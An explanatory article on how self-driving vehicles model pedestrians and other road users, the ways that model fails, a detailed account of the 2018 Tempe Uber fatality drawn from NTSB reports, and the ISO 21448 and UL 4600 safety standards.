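# World-model failures in deployed self-driving vehicles and what they mean for safety assurance

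## How a driving system represents the people and vehicles around it

In a self-driving vehicle, computers steer, accelerate and brake. To do this they need a world model, which is a constantly updated account of what objects are nearby, what kind of thing each one is, how fast it is moving and where it is likely to be in a few seconds. Every driving decision depends on this model, so a vehicle whose brakes, steering and computers all work as designed can still hit someone because the model was wrong about that person.

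"Self-driving" commonly refers to two kinds of product, which differ in who must catch errors in the system's model of its surroundings. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions of road, speed and weather (its operational design domain). A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat runs on an ADS, and nobody in the car is responsible for noticing that the model is wrong. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and take over when it errs.

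A supervised system has to model less than an automated driving system (ADS) does. For example, automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, a narrow form of driver assistance, generally predicts only one to two seconds ahead, typically from the pedestrian's motion alone, and brakes if the driver cannot avoid the collision, according to *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020). An ADS also has to handle ordinary driving, including people at the kerb who may or may not be about to cross.

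### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman is walking along the pavement towards a marked crossing while an automated vehicle approaches at 12 metres per second (43 km/h, or 27 mph). Robotaxi companies publish few details about their software. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is the easiest example for examining how software represents the woman, because its public documentation covers even the default settings. A commercial fleet may work differently.

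The vehicle may carry three kinds of sensor. A camera records colour and shape but does not measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves and gives a coarser picture, but it measures how fast an object is approaching or receding.

Detection turns these returns into objects. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a default setup in which a neural network called CenterPoint processes the lidar points within a square that extends 76.8 metres from the vehicle in each direction. The network outputs a position, shape, class and score for each object, and keeps only objects that score at least 0.35. A second program groups points above the ground into clusters, regardless of what kind of object they come from. Developers can add a short-range detector with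 a grid twice as fine, which mainly helps detect pedestrians and cyclists.

A driving system represents an object's class as a set of labels, each with a probability. Autoware runs on the robotics framework ROS, whose *ObjectClassification* message format has twelve labels, including car, bus, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and "hazard".

A tracker links detections from successive moments into a track, the system's record of one object over time. For each new batch of detections, Autoware's tracker moves its existing tracks forward to the time of the detections, matches tracks to detections, corrects the matched tracks, deletes old or overlapping ones and starts new tracks for unmatched detections. By default it publishes the result ten times a second. The velocity in a track is estimated from successive positions, so a new track gives little information about how its object is moving. In ROS's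 *TrackedObjectKinematics*, the record holds position, velocity and acceleration, each with a covariance (a table of how uncertain the values are and how their errors are correlated). It also has a setting for an object whose long axis is clear but whose front and back are not.

The system then predicts the paths the woman may take in the next few seconds. ROS's *PredictedPath* stores one path as a series of positions at a fixed time step, plus a confidence from 0 to 1. Autoware's *map based prediction* matches a vehicle to a lane on the road map and assigns probabilities to following the lane, changing left and changing right. People near crossings need a different method because lanes are a poor guide to where they will walk.

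Researchers differ on how many paths a system should predict for each pedestrian. *Exploring Shared Gaussian Occupancies* treats the single most likely path as enough for pedestrians, particularly up to six seconds ahead, and uses sets of weighted paths only for cyclists and vehicles. But the woman at the crossing will either turn on to the road or walk on, and a single path leaves out one of those possibilities.

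The planner, the part of the system that chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, receives all of this as one record per object. In the older interface described in Autoware's *Planning*, the record also contains the probability that the object exists and can hold ten predicted paths of up to 100 positions each. The planner then applies rules to these records. For example, Autoware's *behavior velocity crosswalk module* draws an attention area around each crossing and marks a person as someone to yield to if their predicted path enters that area. The planner outputs a list of points for the vehicle to follow, each with a time, a speed and an acceleration.

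With invented values, the woman's passage through the system might look like this:

| Step | What the system stores | The woman near the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor returns | Image pixels, lidar points, radar range and speed | 60 lidar points on an upright shape |
| Detection | Position, shape, score | 40 m ahead, 4 m to the right, score 0.71 |
| Classification | Labels with probabilities | Pedestrian 0.88, bicycle 0.09, unknown 0.03 |
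| Track | Identity, position, velocity, acceleration, uncertainty | No. 214, walking at 1.4 m/s, give or take 0.2 |
| Prediction | Several paths, each with a confidence | Walks on 0.65, turns on to the crossing 0.35 |
| Planner | The vehicle's own path and speed | Slow down, be ready to stop before the crossing |

Besides the list of objects, the perception system also outputs two other things. One is the set of lidar points that belong to any obstacle, labelled or not, so a person whom the detector misses may still show up as something to avoid. The other is a map of blind spots, which Autoware's *Perception Component Design* defines as areas with no information, from which moving objects may jump out. The system can therefore mark the area behind a parked van as unknown, but this does not guarantee that the planner will slow down.

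### When one network does several of the steps

In the chain above, separate programs pass each other records that a person can read. Developers have increasingly merged these steps. In an end-to-end system, a neural network takes in sensor data and outputs a path for the vehicle. Training adjusts all its layers together, so driving errors also change the layers that process the images. Inside such a network, a pedestrian may exist only as a pattern in long lists of numbers called embeddings. An embedding can carry cues about where a person is looking, which the records above have no field for. But after a failure, an investigator may find no entry that shows whether the system classified the person as a pedestrian.

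*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a network that is trained end to end but still outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in explicit form. One part of the network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time for fast reactions. Another part, a vision-language model that processes both images and text, helps with rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this model can signal that the car should take another route. A decoder uses both parts to predict what other road users will do and to generate the vehicle's path, which a separate onboard layer then checks.

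In an August blog post, Waymo (2026) said it keeps two parts because vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. According to *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, the vision-language part is close to what Tesla and Wayve describe for their own systems, and the sensor-fusion part is what makes Waymo's design a hybrid. All of this rests on the companies' own descriptions. Waymo's 2025 account gives no figure for how often the checking layer rejects a path, so an outsider cannot tell how much safety the layer adds.

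### Two things called a world model

Researchers also use "world model" for a neural network that generates how a driving scene unfolds. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) writes it as

$$p_{\theta}(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\leq t},\, a_{\leq t},\, c)$$

This is the probability of the next observation *o*, given all observations and vehicle actions *a* so far and any optional controls *c*; *θ* stands for the values the network has learned. Developers can use such a network to train and test driving software in simulated traffic. Waymo calls its own the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026).

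The two meanings overlap in practice. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines world models as generative networks that also give an agent an internal model for predicting its surroundings. Waymo uses the term for the single large model from which it derives both its driver and its simulator. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) distinguishes networks that output actions from those that generate future observations, and judges that the generators still fall well short of a rigorous simulator.

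From here on, "world model" means the vehicle's own representation of what is around it, including what each thing is and what it will do next. "Learned simulator" means a network that generates driving scenes. A flaw in a world model can injure someone on the road today, while a flaw in a learned simulator distorts a test.

### Six ways the model can be wrong

Autoware lists "error-free recognition" among the non-goals of its perception component and leaves that ambition to those who build on it. Some error is certain, then, and the useful thing is to know what kind. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write the perceived world as the actual world *W* plus an error *ε*:

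$$\mathrm{PEM}(W) = W + \varepsilon$$

The perception error model (PEM) study covers two forms of the error *ε*: missed detections, which come and go at random, and measurement noise. It tests the method on adaptive cruise control, where the main task is to follow the car ahead. A model for city streets with people on them must cover more types of error, including errors about what people will do and why they are there.

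1. The system does not detect the person. Either no detector gives a high enough score, or a later filter removes the object. Suppose a man in dark clothes crouches at the kerb to tie a shoelace, and his lidar points merge with those of a litter bin.

2. The system detects the person but assigns the wrong class. The class affects how the later steps treat the object, so the mistake travels down the chain; Autoware's tracker, for instance, has a static type of track for anything with the label "hazard". Suppose a road worker kneeling among traffic cones gets that label, and the system treats her as fixed to the spot.

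3. The system has the right object and the right class but predicts the wrong path. Suppose a jogger on the pavement turns sharply on to a crossing while every predicted path runs straight on.

4. The system drops a person whom another object hides from the sensors. Engineers call this hiding occlusion. A tracker must delete old tracks at some point, or the model fills up with people who left long ago, and Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* has a default track lifetime of 1.0 second. The manual of the lidar maker Blickfeld spells out the trade-off for its own setting: a high value lets the system pick up the same object again after some frames out of sight, and a low value clears away invisible objects sooner. In 2024 a contributor to Autoware proposed keeping a short history of people at crossings, so that someone who briefly drops out of detection still gets a predicted path from the last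 known position. Suppose a child walks behind a parked van, the track expires, and the child comes out at the far end as a new object with no past.

5. The system misses the person's role or authority. None of the twelve ROS labels separates a police officer from other pedestrians or a school bus from other buses, although both can change what the law requires of a driver. A commercial system may well store such attributes, but it then has to get them right. Suppose an officer at a junction holds up a palm against a green light, and the vehicle plans a path around one more pedestrian.

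6. The system misjudges what its own action will cause. In a chain like Autoware's, the predicted paths are finished before the planner chooses a manoeuvre, so they cannot depend on that choice; the system learns of the reaction only in later cycles. Suppose the vehicle edges forward to get a view past a lorry, and a cyclist, taking this for a refusal to wait, swerves into the next lane.

Some of these errors can cause others. A system that misclassifies a person can also predict the wrong path for them. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test vehicle killed a woman whom its software never classified as a pedestrian and whose path it never correctly predicted. If a system loses track of a person and then registers them as a new object, it has to detect them, classify them and estimate their speed again.

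Lowering the detection thresholds and keeping every track for longer would help a system miss or lose fewer real objects, but would also add more objects to its model that do not exist. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, links such false positives to phantom braking, when a vehicle brakes for nothing. On a busy road, this raises the risk of a rear-end collision. Each threshold is therefore a compromise between the risk of missing real objects and the risk of reacting to false ones, and no setting removes both.

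### Stopping distance, and what a crash can prove

How early the model has to be right depends on how far the vehicle travels before it can stop. During the reaction time *t*, before the brakes act, it covers *v* × *t* at its initial speed *v*. It then slows at a constant rate *a*, which takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*). Together:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

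With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle that was approaching the crossing at 12 metres per second would need 21.6 metres to stop. It would travel 9.6 metres before braking and 12 metres while braking. Each additional tenth of a second of delay, which is one cycle of Autoware's tracker, would add 1.2 metres, and doubling the speed would quadruple the braking distance.

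Vassilev and colleagues use the same formula with the friction of the road in place of *a*. At 30 mph and a reaction time of one second, they get stopping distances of 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet. For automated vehicles they cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds, from cars that Google and Mercedes-Benz tested in California. Google's project became Waymo in 2016, so these figures are weak evidence about present robotaxis. Their criterion for perception is more useful. The system must recognise the object with enough confidence while the vehicle is still farther away than its stopping distance. If recognition comes later, braking can reduce the force of an impact but cannot prevent it.

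The formula also shows why a crash alone does not prove that the model failed. Suppose a man steps out from behind a parked van 18 metres ahead of the vehicle. The system detects him at once, classifies him correctly and predicts that he will keep walking. After the reaction time, 8.4 metres remain for braking, and the vehicle hits him at 6.6 metres per second (about 24 km/h).

Now suppose that he steps out in plain view, 30 metres ahead. The vehicle has room to stop, but the system classifies him as a fixed object and loses a full second before it corrects the error. As in the first crash, 8.4 metres remain for braking and the vehicle hits him at 6.6 metres per second, but this time the model was wrong. To tell the two crashes apart, an investigator needs the vehicle's stored data and an independent reconstruction of the man's position at each moment.

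Even the verdict on the first crash is debatable. At 10 metres per second instead of 12, the vehicle would have stopped in 16.3 metres, short of the man. One could argue that the system modelled everything it could detect, or that it should have allowed for someone standing behind the van. The answer depends on how much caution the designers owed to people out of view, which sensor logs cannot establish. Other crashes have little to do with the model, such as when a driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi, the brakes are worn, or the planner makes a poor choice despite a correct model.

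Most world-model failures probably end without a crash. A pedestrian the system missed may stay on the kerb or jump back, the car may stop for obstacle points it hasn't labelled, or a supervising human may brake. Crash counts therefore leave out many errors that would have injured someone had they happened a second earlier or a metre further on.

Two US federal agencies deal with failures that come to light. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a manufacturer to remedy a safety defect through a recall.

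## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose path was never correctly predicted

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV driven by an ADS that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing. An Uber employee, whom the company called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

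Uber gave investigators the data that the system had recorded, so the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report* list how the software classified Herzberg at each moment and where it expected her to go. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. The final report puts the first detection at 5.6 seconds before impact and the recognition of an emergency at 1.2 seconds. Some accounts still give six and 1.3 seconds, which are the figures from the preliminary report, summarised in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*.

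### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was travelling north in the right-hand lane at 44 mph, just under the speed limit, on a dry road with working streetlights. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the SUV's left, at a point with no crosswalk. Radar detected her about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, where the left-turn lanes begin. The system's account of her then changed as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Assigned class | Earlier positions in use? | Predicted path |
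|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No, first detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | No | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | No | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Yes | Along the left lane, beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Lost at each switch | Switches between standing still and following the left lane |
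| 2.6 | Bicycle | No | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Yes | Along the left lane, beside the SUV |
| 1.5 | Other | No | Stays where it is, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | No | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the pedestrian's predicted paths crossed the SUV's path, so the planner did not brake for her. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, that manoeuvre would no longer have avoided her, and the system registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

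The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Before the impact, the SUV had slowed by a few miles per hour, mainly for a right turn at the next junction.

### How a change of class erased her movement

Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". It predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the places where the software had already detected it) and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, the software generally gave a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

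Although Herzberg was never hidden from the sensors, the software lost her direction of travel whenever it changed her classification, because it stopped using her tracking history. If the new class was "other", the software also assigned her no goal and treated her as a stationary object that mattered only if it lay directly in the SUV's path.

The system also assigned Herzberg the wrong goals. It expected anything it classified as a vehicle or bicycle to travel along the lane, but she was walking across it. Classifying her as a pedestrian would have helped only partly, because the software gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a midblock crossing from a person's measured velocity if it kept detecting and classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

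The NTSB's final report gives two accounts of why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In a passage close to one that Streetsblog (2019) quoted, the NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. In its analysis, the agency instead treats the missing classification, the discarded history and the missing goal as separate weaknesses. The analysis fits better with the report's description of the software, in which location affects an object's goal but there is no sign that it determines whether someone counts as a pedestrian. It is unclear why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a "vehicle" from the lidar data. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is challenging for any ADS.

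Keeping the history might not have been enough. The system classified the pedestrian as a "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so it had up to a second of position data. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 1.4 metres sideways in that time, yet until the class changed again, the system kept predicting a path in the left lane. This suggests that the assumed goal could outweigh the measured movement, but that is an inference, because the NTSB cautions that prediction drew on numerous factors beyond those in its table.

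Uber expected its test vehicles to meet people crossing midblock. The vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had met such pedestrians during tests. Uber's training for operators included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies, which taught them to watch for people crossing outside a crosswalk. However, its software had no goal for pedestrians who crossed there.

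### Room to stop, and the one-second hold

At 43 mph (19.2 metres per second), a vehicle covers about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds, which agrees well with the recorded 107. Uber capped automated braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). At that rate the braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.2^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 26 \text{ metres}$$

That leaves about 80 metres, or a little over four seconds, in which to recognise the danger.

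The margin was smaller in practice because Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Under that limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and the stopping distance from the SUV's speed grows to about 42 metres. To stop within both limits, the SUV had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, Herzberg was about 48 metres ahead 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would still have left enough room to stop.

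If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software began a one-second hold that Uber called action suppression. During this second, the system checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over, but the system did not alert them when the hold began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the hold because it was worried that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

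After the hold, the software braked as hard as its limit allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually. This made hard braking very unlikely in a real emergency, because the vehicle kept closing on the obstacle during the hold. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision at the start of the hold, the collision would be even harder to prevent a second later, unless the obstacle moved away.

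When the hold began in Tempe, Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead, judging by the recorded speeds. The outcomes below follow from the same speeds and ignore the short delay before brakes take effect:

| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Result |
|---|---|
| One-second hold, then a plan to slow gradually (what happened) | Impact at 39 mph |
| One-second hold, then immediate braking at 7 m/s² | Impact at about 37 mph |
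| No hold, braking builds up to 7 m/s² within the jerk limit | Impact at about 31 mph |
| No hold, immediate braking at 7 m/s² | Impact at about 17 mph |
| No hold, immediate braking at 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²), the most the road allowed | Stops less than 2 metres short of her |

The last result is theoretical, since a delay of a tenth of a second would eliminate the margin. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would not have prevented the collision if she had stayed on the same spot, but it would have cut the impact energy to about a fifth. The SUV would also have reached her about 0.4 seconds later, which might have given her time to move further across. Removing the hold while keeping the jerk limit would have achieved much less.

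### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the SUV but switched off whenever Uber's ADS took control. Volvo and Uber told investigators this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritize between competing commands.

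Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In the simulation, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes activated at 1.4 seconds. The SUV missed her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was testing its own product, so this is weak evidence by itself. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was going slightly faster than that.

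Independent tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, support the general result. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the SUV either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its capabilities. A narrow system that did not need to predict Herzberg's path could probably have protected her better than the ADS did.

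### Operator or software

The NTSB's case summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works). It attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

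The evidence against the operator is strong. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. Police tests at the scene showed that a driver could see a person in dark clothes from 637 feet away.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. A driver who first noticed her as the SUV came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, would have had to start full braking within 1.9 seconds. This estimate looks cautious because the agency appears to have reserved the full 2.1 seconds that the SUV takes to stop. A braking car covers only half as much ground in that time as it would without braking, so the driver probably had about a second more.

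Other analyses mainly blame the software. Visual Expert, a site that analyses human factors in accidents, objects that the NTSB did not list the automated driving system as a contributing factor. It faults the software for misidentifying Herzberg, for not recognising that it was outside its operational design domain, and for not asking the operator to take over in time. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the preliminary report, calls the perception system's failure the high-level problem.

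Uber had approved the route, the speed and driving at night, so the SUV was inside its operational design domain by the company's own limits, and the criticism on that point is doubtful. Being inside the domain is arguably worse, since those limits took no account of people crossing midblock. The rest of the criticism is fair about the wording of the probable cause, but in its findings the agency also criticised the software for failing to classify Herzberg and predict her path, and for not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable. The agency treated these as risks that Uber should have managed, reasoning that a system under development will fail and the other layers of protection must allow for it.

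That is a reasonable way to rank the causes for a supervised test, but the agency's own evidence makes it hard to separate the operator's lapse from the design. The agency cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and detect failures less well when failures are rare. Uber nevertheless made a lone operator its main protection in an emergency. About five months before the crash, it had cut its operators from two per vehicle to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had also already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, yet supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car video.

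The ranking understates the software's role if applied to robotaxis. With no operator in the car, the first cause on the list would not apply, but the same prediction error would still be dangerous and would have no human check.

The NTSB's recommendations follow its ranking. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessment reports from companies that test on public roads, and to evaluate those reports. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test and to have experts review the applications, and it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. None of the six recommendations deals directly with how a system should classify objects or predict their movement, although Uber had changed its software by then. The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber in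 April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the agency's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each vehicle and a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software had also changed:

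- It kept an object's earlier positions when the class changed.
- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.
- It no longer held back the brakes in an emergency, and it braked hard even if this could only soften the impact.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, so braking could reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking now stayed on while the ADS drove. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies had agreed when each system's braking command would take priority. The incompatibility that had kept Volvo's emergency braking off in Tempe could therefore be solved within nine months.

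Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It told the NTSB that this version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path. Uber said the SUV would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to avoid her. The claim is plausible, given how much room there was to stop. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail, and the result cannot show how the software would handle a situation they had not studied. Standards bodies later took up that problem.

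Uber also said that removing the hold had not increased false alarms, but this was at speeds of up to 25 mph. In Tempe it had tested at up to 45 mph, where the system has to recognise hazards from much farther away and a needless emergency stop is more dangerous.

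## Safety standards for situations the designers did not foresee, 2019 to 2026

The driving system in the car that hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe reported no fault, but its designers had given it no goal for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. In 2019, standards bodies began to publish guidance on vehicles that have no faults but lack a concept they need.

The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with functional safety, meaning protection against harm from electronics that malfunction. It does not cover harm that occurs when the electronics work as designed but the vehicle meets a situation the designers did not foresee. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Engineers work out what could happen if each function failed, then rate the hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the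 failure would matter, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The rating determines how strictly the company must design and test the function.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a radar that goes dead or a coding error that makes a program depart from its specification. A program that follows its specification exactly has no fault in this sense, even if the specification leaves out people who cross the road between junctions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds no way to validate a safety concept with the measures in ISO 26262 when sensor readings are noisy.

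### ISO 21448: weaknesses that are not faults

ISO 21448 deals with what it calls the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO issued a first version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Its premise, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) reports, is that a system without any ISO 26262 fault can still behave hazardously. The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and divides it into two kinds:

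- In an insufficiency of specification, the engineers asked for the wrong behaviour or left something out. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a specified braking level that is inadequate for the scenario.
- In a performance insufficiency, the engineers asked for the right behaviour but the technology cannot deliver it. An object detector may miss too many obstacles, or a front radar may not reach far enough.

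Either weakness can stay hidden for years until a particular circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, makes the vehicle behave hazardously. Suppose a company specifies that its robotaxi must yield to people at marked crossings, and fits a camera that detects dark clothing poorly in heavy rain. One evening, in heavy rain, a bus stops between two junctions, and a passenger in a dark coat gets off and walks across the road. The specification does not require the robotaxi to yield to her because she is not at a marked crossing, and the camera detects her poorly. The robotaxi does not slow down. Whether it hits her depends on how far away she is and how quickly she moves.

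Flaws in the specification and limits of the camera need separate fixes. Uber's software arguably had both kinds of problem, with the missing goal and the failure to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that these definitions are circular. The standard explains hazardous behaviour in terms of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and defines both of those in terms of hazardous behaviour. This matters because a company has to decide which behaviour is hazardous before it can count how often it occurs. If a robotaxi brakes late but stops a metre short of someone, two competent teams could disagree about whether to record the event as hazardous.

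ISO 21448 then sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are invented:

| Area | Scenarios | Example | What the developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Someone uses a marked crossing in daylight | Confirm by testing that the vehicle copes |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Someone walks out from behind a bus, and the vehicle brakes late in tests | Change the design or restrict where it drives, then test again |
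| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Someone carries a large mirror across the road, which scatters the lidar returns | Search for such cases and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Someone crosses in a carnival costume, and the vehicle would stop correctly | Nothing urgent; testing may turn it into a known case |

The work starts with a written specification and a list of hazards. Engineers look for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them, change the design, and test it on known scenarios. They then search for unknown ones, for example by driving on public roads or randomly varying simulations. If they encounter the man with the mirror, his case moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful redesign moves it to area 1. The search continues after release. The risk from area 3 depends on how many scenarios remain there, how often each one occurs,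 and how badly it could hurt someone.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 has general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for insufficiencies of specification. A missing goal for midblock pedestrians is an insufficiency of specification. The validation-tool project behind *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) put such insufficiencies outside its scope.

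A company can exclude heavy rain from its vehicles' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are meant to drive, but rain may begin during a trip. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety within those conditions is not enough when nobody is driving, because someone or something must also keep the vehicle from operating outside them. By default, the driving system itself must do this, so it has to recognise when it has met a situation it was not built for.

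### UL 4600 and the safety case

A company that has done all this work still has to convince other people that it was enough. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain had already made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988.

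UL 4600 has long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the safety argument must either address or give a reason for leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no minimum number of test miles and no pass mark for a pedestrian detector. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the argument. A reading beyond the threshold means the claim is no longer true, even if nobody has been hurt.

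One branch of a safety case might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On streets with limits up to 30 mph, the system predicts pedestrians crossing anywhere, at least 2.5 seconds before they would meet the vehicle |
| Argument | The system detects people on and beside the road, keeps their earlier positions, and gives each of them a possible path across the road whether or not there is a crossing. A warning of 2.5 seconds is enough to stop |
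| Evidence | In 12,000 midblock crossings recorded by the fleet, the system predicted 99.6% in time |
| Assumptions | Future crossings will resemble the recorded ones. The vehicle can brake at 6 metres per second squared |
| Indicator | Late predictions per 10,000 crossings in service, with an alarm above 50 |

The arithmetic in the argument holds on a dry road. At 30 mph the vehicle travels 33.5 metres in 2.5 seconds, and with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds it needs 25.7 metres to stop. On wet asphalt it may need about twice that distance, so it could hit someone even if the claim about prediction is true. The company would have to lower the speed in rain or require earlier predictions.

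The 99.6% success rate would be too high if the engineers found the 12,000 crossings by searching the recordings for tracks labeled "pedestrian". Uber's system never gave Herzberg that label, so a person like her would be missing from both the total and the failures, and the table would not show the omission. The 48 late predictions also need a closer look, because if most of them involved people pushing bicycles, the system could be failing nearly everyone in that group while its average stayed high.

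The indicator might have the same blind spot, because a vehicle cannot count a late prediction for a person it never detected. The company could reprocess its recordings with a slower, more accurate program that also uses later frames, in which the person may be easier to recognise. It could also collect reports from people outside the company. If the indicator works, it can give warning before a crash. Suppose a street market opens on the route and late predictions rise from 40 to 70 per 10,000 crossings. The company can then no longer assume that future crossings will resemble the recorded ones, and it has to fix the claim or keep its vehicles off that street.

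It is harder to say whether 99.6% is good enough. For systems that do not depend on constant human supervision, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance figures for its components, but as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* complains, it is vague on how. Suppose the company accepts one collision with a crossing pedestrian per 10 million kilometres, and its vehicles meet one such crossing per 100 kilometres. If *q* is the share of late predictions that end in a collision, then

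$$10^{-7} = 10^{-2} \times 0.004 \times q, \qquad q = \frac{1}{400}$$

So 399 of every 400 late predictions would have to end harmlessly, either because the pedestrian steps back or because the vehicle brakes for lidar points it has not labelled. The company needs evidence for that figure too, and it cannot simply multiply the failure rates of its detector and its backup, because the same darkness or rain may cause both to fail.

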